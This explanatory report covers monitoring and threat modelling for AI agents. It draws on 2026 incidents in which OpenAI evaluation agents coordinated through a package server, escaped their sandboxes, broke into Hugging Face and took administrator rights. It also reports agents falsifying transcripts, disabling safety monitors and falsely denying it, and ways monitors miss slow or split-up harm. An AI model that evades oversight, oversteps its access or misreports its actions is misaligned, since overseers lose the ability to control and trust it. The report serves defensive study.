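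| | The model is misaligned | The model is not misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| The run deviates from the baseline | It sends a confidential paper to a journalist to expose wrongdoing, although nobody asked for this | It sends a first email to a newly hired second lawyer |
| The run matches the baseline | It leaves damaging documents out of its summaries, as it has done since its first day | It summarises the folder accurately and emails the usual lawyer |

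As the email to the second lawyer shows, a system can deviate from its baseline without being misaligned. Misalignment can also produce no deviation if the baseline came from runs with the same fault, as it did for the incomplete summaries.

Some harmful runs also belong in the top right-hand cell. If a planted instruction or a faulty address book sends the paper to a newspaper, the flag is correct but the model may not be misaligned. If misalignment caused two of the ten harmful runs in the first example, only about one flag in 5,300 would identify a misaligned model.

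### Harmful runs that look normal

Chetan Arora told The Indian Express that current monitoring is especially likely to miss slow, persistent attempts, coordination between agents, agents that edit their own logs, and authorised tools used for unintended purposes. Tamper-evident logs and a second writer help against edited logs. They help less against the other three, because an accurate log may contain nothing that looks unusual.

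Behaviour that was already present when the firm built its baseline is especially hard to detect. If the document agent has always left damaging documents out of its summaries, more runs from the same agent will only make the omission look more normal. The firm could compare the summaries with those of a different model, or with summaries people wrote from the same files. A different model would cost less, but it might share the fault if its developer trained it in a similar way.

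An agent can use a permitted tool for the wrong purpose while making a familiar sequence of calls. On the purchasing agent, TraceAegis found all 150 malicious traces with an unfamiliar sequence, with all five models. It missed between 20 and 86 of the 150 traces with a familiar sequence but the wrong content, depending on the model. The clinic results differed. With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis missed nine of the unfamiliar sequences and only two of the familiar ones, so its ability to judge content varies considerably between jobs.

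Harm can also build up from steps that each look innocent. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on conversations in which a user had split a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests. The best monitors separated harmful from benign conversations well, with an AUC of 0.95. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

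However, AUC doesn't account for when a flag arrives. Pramod and colleagues therefore also used a measure that gave credit only if the first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the tool call that completed the goal. An earlier flag interrupts an agent that has done nothing wrong, and a later one comes too late to stop data from leaving. All the monitors did poorly on split-up requests by this measure.

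Showing a monitor more of the history may not be enough. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code submissions. Monitors that only received more history missed the task, but one that tracked accumulated suspicion across submissions caught it. For the document agent, the firm could keep a running total of confidential pages sent to each recipient over several months, because a per-email limit would miss a slow leak.

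### Checking the outcome

A firm can avoid some of these problems by checking what changed in the world instead of whether the run looked normal. Naagarajan and Streif used a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and success depends on the final state of a database. Most failures occur when the agent stops too early, often by handing the customer over to a person. These failures produce no error message, and the agent's last reply is fluent and polite.

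The database check gave a definite answer for each of the 660 runs, 596 of which had failed. The monitors had much more difficulty:

| Monitor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge (Mistral-24B) | 0.43 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| The agent's internal activity compared with successful runs | 0.79 |

The judge called 99% of the runs failures, and its confidence scores were no better than guessing. A stronger judge might do better, but Naagarajan and Streif cite a broader test on a related benchmark in which no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies exceeded 0.65. The internal-activity monitor did worse on a subset of runs without tool errors, with an AUC of 0.62 and a confidence interval whose lower bound was just above chance.

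Outcome checks would suit much of the document agent's work. Each evening, a program could compare the mail gateway's deliveries with the approved recipients for each legal matter. This would find the newspaper email even if the run looked ordinary.

The check works only where the firm can specify the right outcome and has a trustworthy record of the actual one. For example, no database contains the correct summary of a folder, so a person would have to read the documents to find what the agent left out. An evening check also comes too late to stop an email. It may reveal little about the cause of a failure either, since Naagarajan and Streif could identify a step that made success impossible in only 66 of the 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent had given up while it could still have succeeded.

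### Comparing groups of agents

Coordinated agents may each do something too minor to flag. Arora says this happened before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, when the danger was visible only in the group's combined behaviour.

A group-level baseline describes what many agents normally do together. Suppose a company runs 500 agents, and each has a 1% chance of contacting a new outside address on a given day. On average, five agents will do so each day, so a single contact is unremarkable. But if the agents act independently, 25 of them are extremely unlikely to do so on the same day by chance.

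Agents often have good reasons to change their behaviour at the same time. If the company gives all 500 agents a new tool, they may all begin to contact the same new address that afternoon. The group-level detector would raise an alarm, and someone would have to check it against the list of recent software updates. There is also less data for a group baseline, because a year of work by 500 agents contains only 365 group-days. Even if the detector raised no false alarms all year, its true false-alarm rate could be almost 1% of days, or about three a year. That would be a light workload, but the false-alarm rate doesn't measure how many coordinated attacks the detector would catch.

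The company also has to decide which agents belong to the group. Arora warns that if the company's agents negotiate or exchange data with another company's agents, neither company may be able to see the whole chain of activity. A group-level baseline can't solve this unless the companies share some of their logs.

### Random review of unflagged runs

A firm that reviews only flagged runs can't find out what its detector misses, so it should also review a random sample of unflagged runs. Random sampling doesn't require a theory of what misbehaviour looks like.

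A small sample can easily give false comfort. Suppose reviewers examine 300 random unflagged runs and find nothing harmful. By the same calculation as before, up to 1% of unflagged runs could still be harmful:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A 1% limit on the share of unflagged runs that are harmful allows up to 10,000 harmful runs in a million unflagged ones. It does not limit the share of harmful runs that the detector misses. If the detector missed those 10,000 and flagged another ten, it would have missed 99.9% of the harmful runs, and the sample of unflagged runs would still have a 5% chance of containing no harmful ones.

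The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful run they examine. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 2%. The firm could test the reviewers by mixing staged harmful runs into the sample.

Larger samples are much more informative, but people can't review them without help from a model. OpenAI uses a model to review a random 5% sample. A 5% sample of a million unflagged runs would contain 50,000. If none of those were harmful and the reviewer made no mistakes, there would probably be fewer than 60 harmful runs among the million. But a reviewer with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 500 harmless runs in the sample, so the base-rate problem would return on a smaller scale.

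A firm with limited time can learn more from a sample by choosing which runs to draw it from. Suppose 20,000 of the million unflagged runs sent an attachment outside the firm. If reviewers examine 300 random runs from this group and find no leaks, there could still be up to about 200 leaks among the 20,000. If they found none in 300 random runs from the full million, there could still be up to about 10,000. The lower limit takes the same amount of work, but it covers only leaks by email.

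## What logs and alerts showed in the incidents of 2026

Two weeks before agents in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a detector at OpenAI raised an alert about agents in the same test. OpenAI's staff investigated, understood much of what was going on and let the run continue. Reviewing a random sample of runs helps when a detector misses something, but this detector had worked. AI companies disclosed several other incidents that year, and the weak point varied.

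### Warning signs at OpenAI

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent has to find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they could all download software packages from one internal server. They learned to leave each other messages on this server and to reach the internet through flaws in it.

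OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence of events, with all times in UTC:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, one agent left a note on the server asking others for a missing file | No known response |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the messages and instances of forbidden internet access |
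| 26–27 June | In an ExploitGym evaluation, agents gained administrator rights on the server | A security tool raised an alert about network scanning; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents made the server fail | After a second alert, responders discovered the takeover, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7–8 July | Agents reached the internet again, at 00:06 on 8 July | OpenAI had rebuilt the server and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July |
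| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No alert that led to a response until 19 July |

The responders on 27 June got the diagnosis largely right. They traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognised that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the wider network. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to scan and probe, so the flagged activity may have looked normal for the task.

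One team had seen the message board in use in late May, and the June responders had also identified it. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July alert a week later were unaware of the board and its significance.

The July repairs closed the route that agents had used to become administrators and removed the password they all shared. But OpenAI restarted the evaluations, and agents found another way to the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. Some of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board was in use.

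OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company already monitored models' written reasoning in many of its most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. The monitors would have had plenty to flag there, such as one agent writing that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then weighing this against its goal of finding a solution. Because the reasoning was so open, OpenAI's newer monitors would plausibly have caught the attack early, as they did when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity.

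The stored training records also contained signs that OpenAI found only afterwards, when it counted how often agents had communicated without permission in one of the training runs behind the research model. Serious cases, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply, but a dashboard that counted all such messages together would have shown almost no change because the overall rate stayed roughly constant.

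### Detection at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had its own monitoring, in which a language model separates real security problems from everyday noise. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with detecting the attack by connecting several signals.

Detection came late. OpenAI's timeline puts the first confirmed leak of data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. The last action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after its security team had cut the attacker's network access. That gave the agents nearly 58 hours, mostly over a weekend.

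noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an IT firm's summary, describes what caused the delay. Several layers of security software had produced signals, but nobody raised their severity or put them together while the attack was under way. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

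Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions. According to its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the actions ran from 02:28 on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July and fell into about 6,280 clusters. By noze's count, 7,677 of the actions, or 44%, took place on 11 July.

The most useful logs came from outside both companies. The agents had taken over a sandbox belonging to a cloud provider's customer and used it as a base for the whole attack. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox and matched them with its own platform's logs. It could not have counted on getting the sandbox logs, and without them it would probably have had a much less detailed record of how the agents prepared their attacks.

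The logs were also hard to read because the agents had encrypted many of the programs and much of the data they sent. According to noze, a simple search recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face found the rest in the same logs after working out how to decode the traffic.

Hugging Face used AI models for the analysis and estimates that the work took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. It switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. A firm that plans to use a model to investigate incidents should therefore test it on realistic attack data before an incident happens.

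The two companies' reconstructions disagree on some times. In noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the agent was running commands with full control of the outside sandbox from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's timeline has the first command there at 08:30 and the first confirmed full control at 11:34. The companies may have recovered different records or counted different events as the first. Investigators would have to resolve this difference to establish what the agents did that morning and in what order.

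### Matching the two companies' logs

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its data was affected.

OpenAI made the connection after a separate alert. At 12:03 on 19 July, its security tool flagged unusual requests to the system that controls access rights. While investigating, OpenAI searched an outside storage account that its agents had been using, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials there. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. It had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. Neither company had identified the attacker from its own logs, but sharing these details made the attacker's identity fairly clear within a day.

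OpenAI informed Hugging Face and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July, eight weeks after its staff first saw agents using the message board.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

OpenAI began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. The agents were by this time attacking OpenAI's own systems, and much of the damage happened while the responders were still investigating:

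- At 14:43, agents stole credentials that they used to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.
- At 15:59, they gained full control of one of the underlying machines.
- At 16:48, they created a new administrator account.
- At 17:34, they solved the hacking task that OpenAI had set them.

Overnight, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 package repositories that the agents had used for messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test on 19 July, a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Material left by an attacking agent can therefore help later agents even after the original run has ended.

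Shutting down the model itself took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but OpenAI later found another version with little traffic and shut it down on 29 July. An operator needs a complete log of where a model is running to stop every copy.

### What outside investigators added

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

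Hugging Face, which could see only the agents' actions, inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. Many could already produce the right answer by a shortcut, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. This supports keeping reasoning traces, because the two motives could lead to much the same break-in but call for different repairs.

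The messages were also important for tracing causes. OpenAI describes a case in which an agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. A log with a separate field for human approval would have shown that no person had approved the action. But the log of the first agent's run would not show why the second agent had posted the message.

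This kind of influence was common. Wijk and colleagues found that in nine of 30 randomly sampled agent runs, the agent had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. An investigator who restored one of these agents to an earlier state and reran it alone might not reproduce what happened, because part of the cause was in other runs.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two findings come from separate reviews, and the investigators' task did not include checking OpenAI's report. Comparing the transcripts with a second writer's record, if one exists for these runs, would be the best way to establish how far each can be trusted.

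Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at activity from 7 to 13 July, so they did not investigate the earlier training incidents or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They report that a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from their data. Because there were over a thousand very long transcripts, they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

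They also depended on OpenAI, which chose the period they could study, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit they value at roughly $400,000. They acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some decisions about the text, but they stand by their conclusions. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back in August and provided a fuller set of transcripts.

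### A fast alert and a failed stop

In its August report, OpenAI said it was building tools to halt evaluations quickly and eventually wanted severe cases to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. An incident in a training run on 20 September showed why automatic shutdown is harder than sending an alert.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and staff stopped the run by hand after about two and a half hours.

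Detection was much better than in July, and the alert arrived within OpenAI's 30-minute target. OpenAI allows staff a further 30 minutes to rule out a serious violation, but the manual stop came well after that. Faster detection would have saved at most 15 minutes, while a working stop could have saved about two hours.

A company can test its stop mechanism without waiting for an agent to misbehave. It could start a harmless run at an unannounced time, trigger the shutdown and measure the time until the last process ends.

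### Access that went unnoticed for two months

In a case involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the access happened in June but wasn't discovered until August, and notification followed in September. If an alert went off in June, it didn't lead anyone to discover the access at the time.

Such a delay makes log retention important. Under a 30-day limit, such as Anthropic's default for business customers in 2025, records from June would have been deleted before anyone looked for them in August, unless someone had flagged them for longer storage. Even if the investigation is quick, the people or organisations affected can't protect themselves until someone notifies them.

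### The transcripts outside the search

Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during evaluations. The company used AI to help search 141,000 transcripts for past incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts that later turned out to include a fourth incident.

When a company discovers a new kind of misbehaviour, it makes sense to search old transcripts for it, because nobody knew to look for it when the runs took place. AI can search far more transcripts than people could. But any incident whose transcript isn't included will be missed, and a number as large as 141,000 can make the search seem complete.

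A company can reduce this risk by having the system that starts each run keep an independent list of runs, then comparing that list with the transcripts it searched. If 150,000 runs started and the search covered 141,000, the company should account for the other 9,000 before reporting how many incidents there were. (The 150,000 and 9,000 figures are invented.) The same check exposed the document agent's fourth email, when the mail gateway's count didn't match the agent's log.

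### Two agents that weakened monitoring

On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened monitoring during internal coding work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol suppressed automatic security alerts on 3 October. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor while copying existing code, then incorrectly claimed it hadn't. OpenAI did not place either incident in its most severe category.

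According to OpenAI, both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring but interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. The first agent had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it decided that these also covered safety notifications. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI is investigating whether the models followed instructions overzealously or tend to avoid monitoring, and says it doesn't yet have "a satisfying explanation".

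### Comparing the failures

The incidents illustrate five kinds of failure. This excludes the October case, which OpenAI is still investigating, and the Medicare case, where the dates alone aren't enough to identify the fault.

| Failure | Example | Consequence | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | Reasoning monitors did not cover the July evaluations | Eight days between the first leak from Hugging Face and OpenAI's alert | Monitor every run in which a model can use tools |
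| Flag not acted on | OpenAI's alert of 27 June | The run continued, and the break-in followed two weeks later | Decide in advance who must stop a run and on what evidence |
| Failed response | The automatic stop on 20 September | About two and a half hours until a manual stop | Test the stop regularly |
| Incomplete search | The transcripts that Anthropic's search missed | A fourth incident stayed hidden for longer | Compare the search with an independent list of runs |
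| Unreliable record | Falsified passages in some July transcripts | Investigators can't take every entry at face value | Keep a record that the agent can't reach |

A better detector would directly help only with the first of these. It might make the second worse if it sent more alerts to people who already had trouble deciding which ones justified stopping a run. The other remedies are mostly organisational, and some would take little effort. OpenAI lost two weeks because of the decision of 27 June, and avoiding that would have required a rule or a better-informed phone call rather than a new monitor.

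That decision may have been more reasonable than it looks in hindsight, because OpenAI was running tests designed to make agents attack software, and similar alerts may often have been harmless. The company hasn't published how many there were, so outsiders can't judge how unusual this one was. If staff had stopped every evaluation in which an agent scanned a network, they might have stopped many for no reason. The discovery of a message board between agents that were supposed to be isolated was a much stronger reason to stop, since no task in the evaluation called for one.

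These cases are also an incomplete sample, because they include only incidents that somebody discovered and disclosed. An agent that triggered no alert and left no trace in a later search would be missing. The companies themselves supplied most of the timelines. Noze points out that the detailed account of the intrusion came from the victim and that no outside forensic team had confirmed it.

The cases at OpenAI and Anthropic arose in training, evaluation or internal use, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that customers use. OpenAI says its products have safeguards that the July evaluations lacked. When it repeated the ExploitGym test with the harness and standing instructions from ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell, by a factor of more than 100 in the largest reduction. OpenAI also took the reviewer that checks risky actions in its coding product,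 ran it on a set of the July runs, and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary, and it chose the runs itself. The October incidents are a reason to be cautious about relying on any safeguard that an agent can switch off.

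## How monitoring differs from threat modelling

OpenAI designed its research sandboxes to prevent uncontrolled network traffic, connections to forbidden destinations and network activity that nobody could trace to a model. It says these controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. Its logs later showed agents doing things it hadn't expected, such as leaving each other messages on a package server.

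Threat modelling means working out in advance what could go wrong with a system and what to do about it, whereas monitoring means observing what the system actually does. Both can miss things, whether a threat left out of the model or an event the monitor fails to detect.

### Five steps

Fifteen security specialists wrote the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, which builds the work around four questions. A team asks what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it did a good enough job. Adam Shostack introduced the questions in his book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*, according to Tufts University. Dividing "what can go wrong" into sources and routes gives five steps, which the document agent's firm could follow like this:

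1. **List what needs protection.** The firm wants to protect the confidential papers, the agent's email account and the log. Teaching material from the University of Wisconsin–Madison also has teams identify trust boundaries, the points where data passes between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. An outsider's document crosses one when the harness gives its text to the model.
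2. **List who or what could cause harm.** This includes outsiders, employees, administrators, faulty software and the model itself.
3. **Work out the routes.** An outsider can't open the folder but may be able to get a document into it.
4. **Choose controls.** The mail gateway could refuse any recipient who isn't on an approved list.
5. **Check the controls.** The firm could plant a harmless instruction in a test folder and see whether the gateway stops the resulting email.

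### STRIDE and attack trees

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999 as a checklist for finding threats. Each letter stands for a type of threat.

| Category | Example for the document agent |
|---|---|
| Spoofing: pretending to be someone else | An outsider signs in as alvarez |
| Tampering: changing data or software | An intruder edits the address book |
| Repudiation: denying an action | alvarez denies having approved an email |
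| Information disclosure | A newspaper receives a confidential paper |
| Denial of service | Somebody fills the folder with so many files that the agent can't finish |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining extra access | The agent gets into another client's folder |

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, adds two categories for AI agents. "Lack of Accountability" covers actions without a clear owner, and "Misunderstanding" covers a model that misjudges a situation because it lacks context or because someone has interfered.

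STRIDE is good for finding types of harm but reveals little about how they happen. The newspaper email counts as information disclosure whether a planted instruction, an employee, a bad lookup or the model caused it. An attack tree, a method that Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, shows the routes. It starts with the harm and divides it into the conditions that would produce it:

- A newspaper receives the confidential paper if **any** of these happens:
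  - The agent emails it, which requires **both** of these:
    - The newspaper's address reaches the email call, through a planted instruction, the employee's request, a bad lookup or the model's own choice.
    - No check stops the email.
  - The agent uploads it to a public website.
  - Somebody copies it from the log.

The tree helps the firm decide where to put a control. Suppose each of the four causes has an independent 2% chance of putting the newspaper's address into an email call in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

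1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 7.8%

Eliminating planted instructions would reduce the chance of a leak by email only to 5.9%. A gateway check that stops 95% of leaking emails, whatever their cause, would reduce it to about 0.4%. These numbers are invented, and real estimates would be very rough. Still, a control that covers several routes is often the best place to start. The tree also includes a leak that doesn't involve email, since a detailed log contains copies of the papers.

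### Catalogues of threats to AI

A team that lists threats from memory will miss some, so it can check its list against a public catalogue such as ATLAS, which is maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes ATLAS as a knowledge base of how adversaries attack AI systems and how to defend them. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* counts roughly 101 techniques in the May 2026 release, grouped under 16 tactics (the attackers' immediate aims).

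Zenity, a security company that contributed to ATLAS, describes a technique that is particularly relevant to the document agent. Attackers use prompts to make an agent send confidential data out through its own tools, for instance by email. The data is in the tool's arguments, so the action can look legitimate.

The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* is shorter and easier to use as a checklist. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, released it in December 2025 after work by more than 100 experts, according to OWASP (2025). Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) summarise the ten risks, which include goal hijacking through hidden prompts, misuse of legitimate tools, abuse of identity and privileges, poisoned memory, and polished explanations that persuade people to approve harmful actions.

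The tenth risk, "Rogue Agents", covers misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. ATLAS concentrates on adversaries who attack AI systems, so a firm that used only ATLAS could easily overlook its own model as a possible source of harm.

### A threat model for the document agent

To monitor threats, the firm needs to turn each one into something it can check. For each threat, the table lists a log field, a rule and the component that should write the record.

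| Threat | Log field | Rule | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction makes the agent email a paper to an outsider | Actual recipient and attachment fingerprint | Hold emails to addresses off the approved list | Mail gateway |
| An employee uses the agent to leak a paper | Identities of the requester and approver | Require a second person to approve any new recipient | Authorization server |
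| The address book returns the wrong contact | Name requested, address returned, date of last change | Hold the email if the entry has changed since its last use | Address-book server |
| A hurried approver accepts everything | Prompt shown, times of request and approval | Flag approvals that take under three seconds | Authorization server |
| The harness omits an email from its log | Correlation identifier of each delivery | Compare deliveries with the agent's log every evening | Mail gateway |
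| Somebody rewrites the log | Root of each day's entries | Recompute the root and compare it with the saved copy | Outside auditor |
| The model leaves damaging documents out of summaries | Files read, summary text, model version | Compare a random sample with summaries that people wrote | Logging proxy between harness and model |

The harness doesn't appear as a writer because the threat model includes a harness that omits entries. The fields include exact details such as the recipient. Zhao notes that OWASP's guidance on tool misuse also calls for such details.

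Some of these records can support prevention as well as detection. Zhao recommends that the gateway check the authorization server's grant before delivering an email, which would block unauthorized emails instead of detecting them afterwards.

### Tampering and repudiation

Tamper-evident logs belong under two of STRIDE's categories. One of them is tampering, because the firm has to protect the log itself. A hash chain with an outside anchor only makes changes to the log detectable, so the firm also needs to restrict who can write to it.

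The log is a control against repudiation. If alvarez denies approving an email, a hash chain isn't enough, and the firm needs an approval signed with a key that only alvarez holds. Even then, alvarez could claim that somebody else used the key.

The threat model determines whom the log must be protected from. If the firm worries only about outside intruders, its own signatures may be enough, but a client who suspects the firm itself would need someone else to hold the roots.

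In Bindschaedler and colleagues' threat model for their Flight Recorder's log, the attacker takes over the agent's computer at some point and can then try all four kinds of tampering that they tested. They require at least one of three conditions to hold: the published roots remain available and unchanged, the verifier's keys and any outside watchers remain secure, or a copy of the log exists on another machine. A buyer can ask a supplier which of these conditions its product relies on and who is responsible for it.

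The log does little against the other four categories by itself, and it can make information disclosure worse if the firm doesn't encrypt it.

### How the two compare

| | Threat modelling | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Usually before deployment, then after changes | During and after runs |
| Input | Designs, permissions, policies and known attacks | Records of actual runs |
| Output | Threats and the controls chosen for them | Flags on particular actions or runs |
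| Typical error | Omitting a threat | Missing a harmful event or flagging a harmless one |
| Success | The harm becomes impossible or less likely | Somebody learns of the harm in time to stop or limit it |

Threat modelling lets a team fix a weakness that has never caused an event. Shostack, in *Threat Modeling*, argues that starting from a system's architecture lets a team concentrate on its most important parts instead of reacting to whatever a security test finds. If the document agent has permission to email any address, the firm can remove that permission before the first run, whereas a monitor has nothing to flag until the agent uses it.

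Monitoring can reveal events that the design doesn't account for. The firm's diagram may show every external email passing through the gateway, but only a network record will reveal that an agent sent one by another route.

A detector is also much easier to measure than a threat model. The firm can stage 20 harmful runs and count how many the detector flags, but nobody has a complete list of threats against which to score a threat model. This limits the detector's score too, because whoever designs the staged runs will usually base them on threats the firm has already thought of. A detector that flags 19 of the 20 may still miss every threat the firm omitted.

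A monitor can therefore miss the same threats as the threat model. If nobody considers uploads to public websites, the log may not record the destination, and no rule or staged run will cover such uploads. The Threat Modeling Manifesto warns against focusing too heavily on particular adversaries, assets or techniques, and recommends involving people with varied viewpoints. For the document agent, the group might include a lawyer who knows which papers would do the most damage if leaked, as well as the engineers who built the harness.

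### When the agent itself is the threat

A conventional threat model often puts the attacker outside a trust boundary and the system inside it. Misalignment doesn't fit this arrangement, because the agent that the firm wants to protect from planted instructions may also be the source of harm. The agent already has legitimate access to the folder and the email account, which it needs to do its job. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes rogue agents as compromised or misaligned agents that act maliciously "while appearing legitimate".

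Companies face a similar problem with dishonest employees, and some of the same controls work. The firm can limit the agent to one matter's folder, require a second approval for new recipients and keep the log where the agent can't write to it. But the comparison has limits, because if a model has a harmful tendency, every agent running on it may share that tendency, including an agent the firm uses as a reviewer.

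The firm knows roughly why a competitor might want a client's papers, but it may have no idea what a misaligned model would pursue, so it can't rely on guessing the model's motive. It is safer to ask what harm the model could do with each of its permissions. An agent that can read the folder and write summaries can hide a damaging document, even if it can't send email.

This approach would also have drawn attention to the monitoring code at OpenAI. In the October incidents, two agents weakened monitoring while doing ordinary coding work that required them to edit software. A threat model that treated the agents only as targets could have missed this risk. If it had also treated them as possible sources of harm, an obvious rule would have been to require separate approval for any change to monitoring. That rule would be useful whether the agents wanted to avoid monitoring or misunderstood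 their instructions.

### Revising the threat model

Unexpected records show where a threat model was wrong, and the public catalogues depend on such records. MITRE (2026) investigated incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, by matching the observed behaviour to ATLAS techniques and diagramming the order of events. This revealed chokepoints, the techniques that attackers relied on. Blocking a chokepoint can interrupt several attacks, much as the gateway check does in the document agent's attack tree.

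Records can also correct assumptions about who is dangerous. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) mapped a year of attacks that used AI onto ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of cyberattack techniques. The patterns they found cast doubt on judging an attacker's risk by technical sophistication or range of techniques. This makes sense if a model can supply skills the attacker lacks.

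The catalogues also help defenders decide what to log. In October 2026, the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks had 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). It also listed 703 detection strategies and 106 data components, which are kinds of information that a defender can record. There are fewer than half as many data components as techniques, so a firm doesn't need a new log for every threat.

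OpenAI revised its threat model in its August report on the Hugging Face attack. It advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, proceeds one step at a time or is limited by how much human attackers can coordinate. Agents can share discoveries and combine weaknesses, passwords and permissions into attack routes that nobody would notice by assessing each weakness separately.

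For example, many agents shared a password for downloading software packages, and they used it to build the first message board. A search for software bugs would not have found this problem, because the agents exploited no flaw and the server accepted a valid password. The danger came from combining the password with a place to write files and many agents that could read them.

The records also showed a reason for the agents' behaviour that a list of permissions would not have shown. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's internal tests. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI concluded that the difficult tasks were a significant factor in agents probing their sandboxes. A company running similar tests should therefore treat impossible tasks as a risk, and watch agents more closely when they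 have spent a long time on one.

OpenAI also expects agents to attack the controls, so it recommends several independent controls for each security objective. In the attack-tree example, adding an approval step that also stops 95% of bad emails would cut the yearly risk from about 0.4% to 0.02%, provided the two controls fail independently. If an agent can switch off both with the same stolen password, the second control may add almost no protection.

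Most of the threat-model advice in the report's security section concerns outside attackers who might use groups of agents, while a separate section covers alignment. A firm that follows this division too closely could end up with two threat models with a gap between them. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It is developing common escalation triggers, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. The triggers are rules that a monitor can apply, based on lessons from July.

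A threat model also goes out of date when the system changes. OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can open a security gap. It recommends using AI agents to keep testing whether the most important protections still hold. A simpler option for the document agent's firm could be to review its threat model whenever the agent gets a new tool, a new model or access to another folder.

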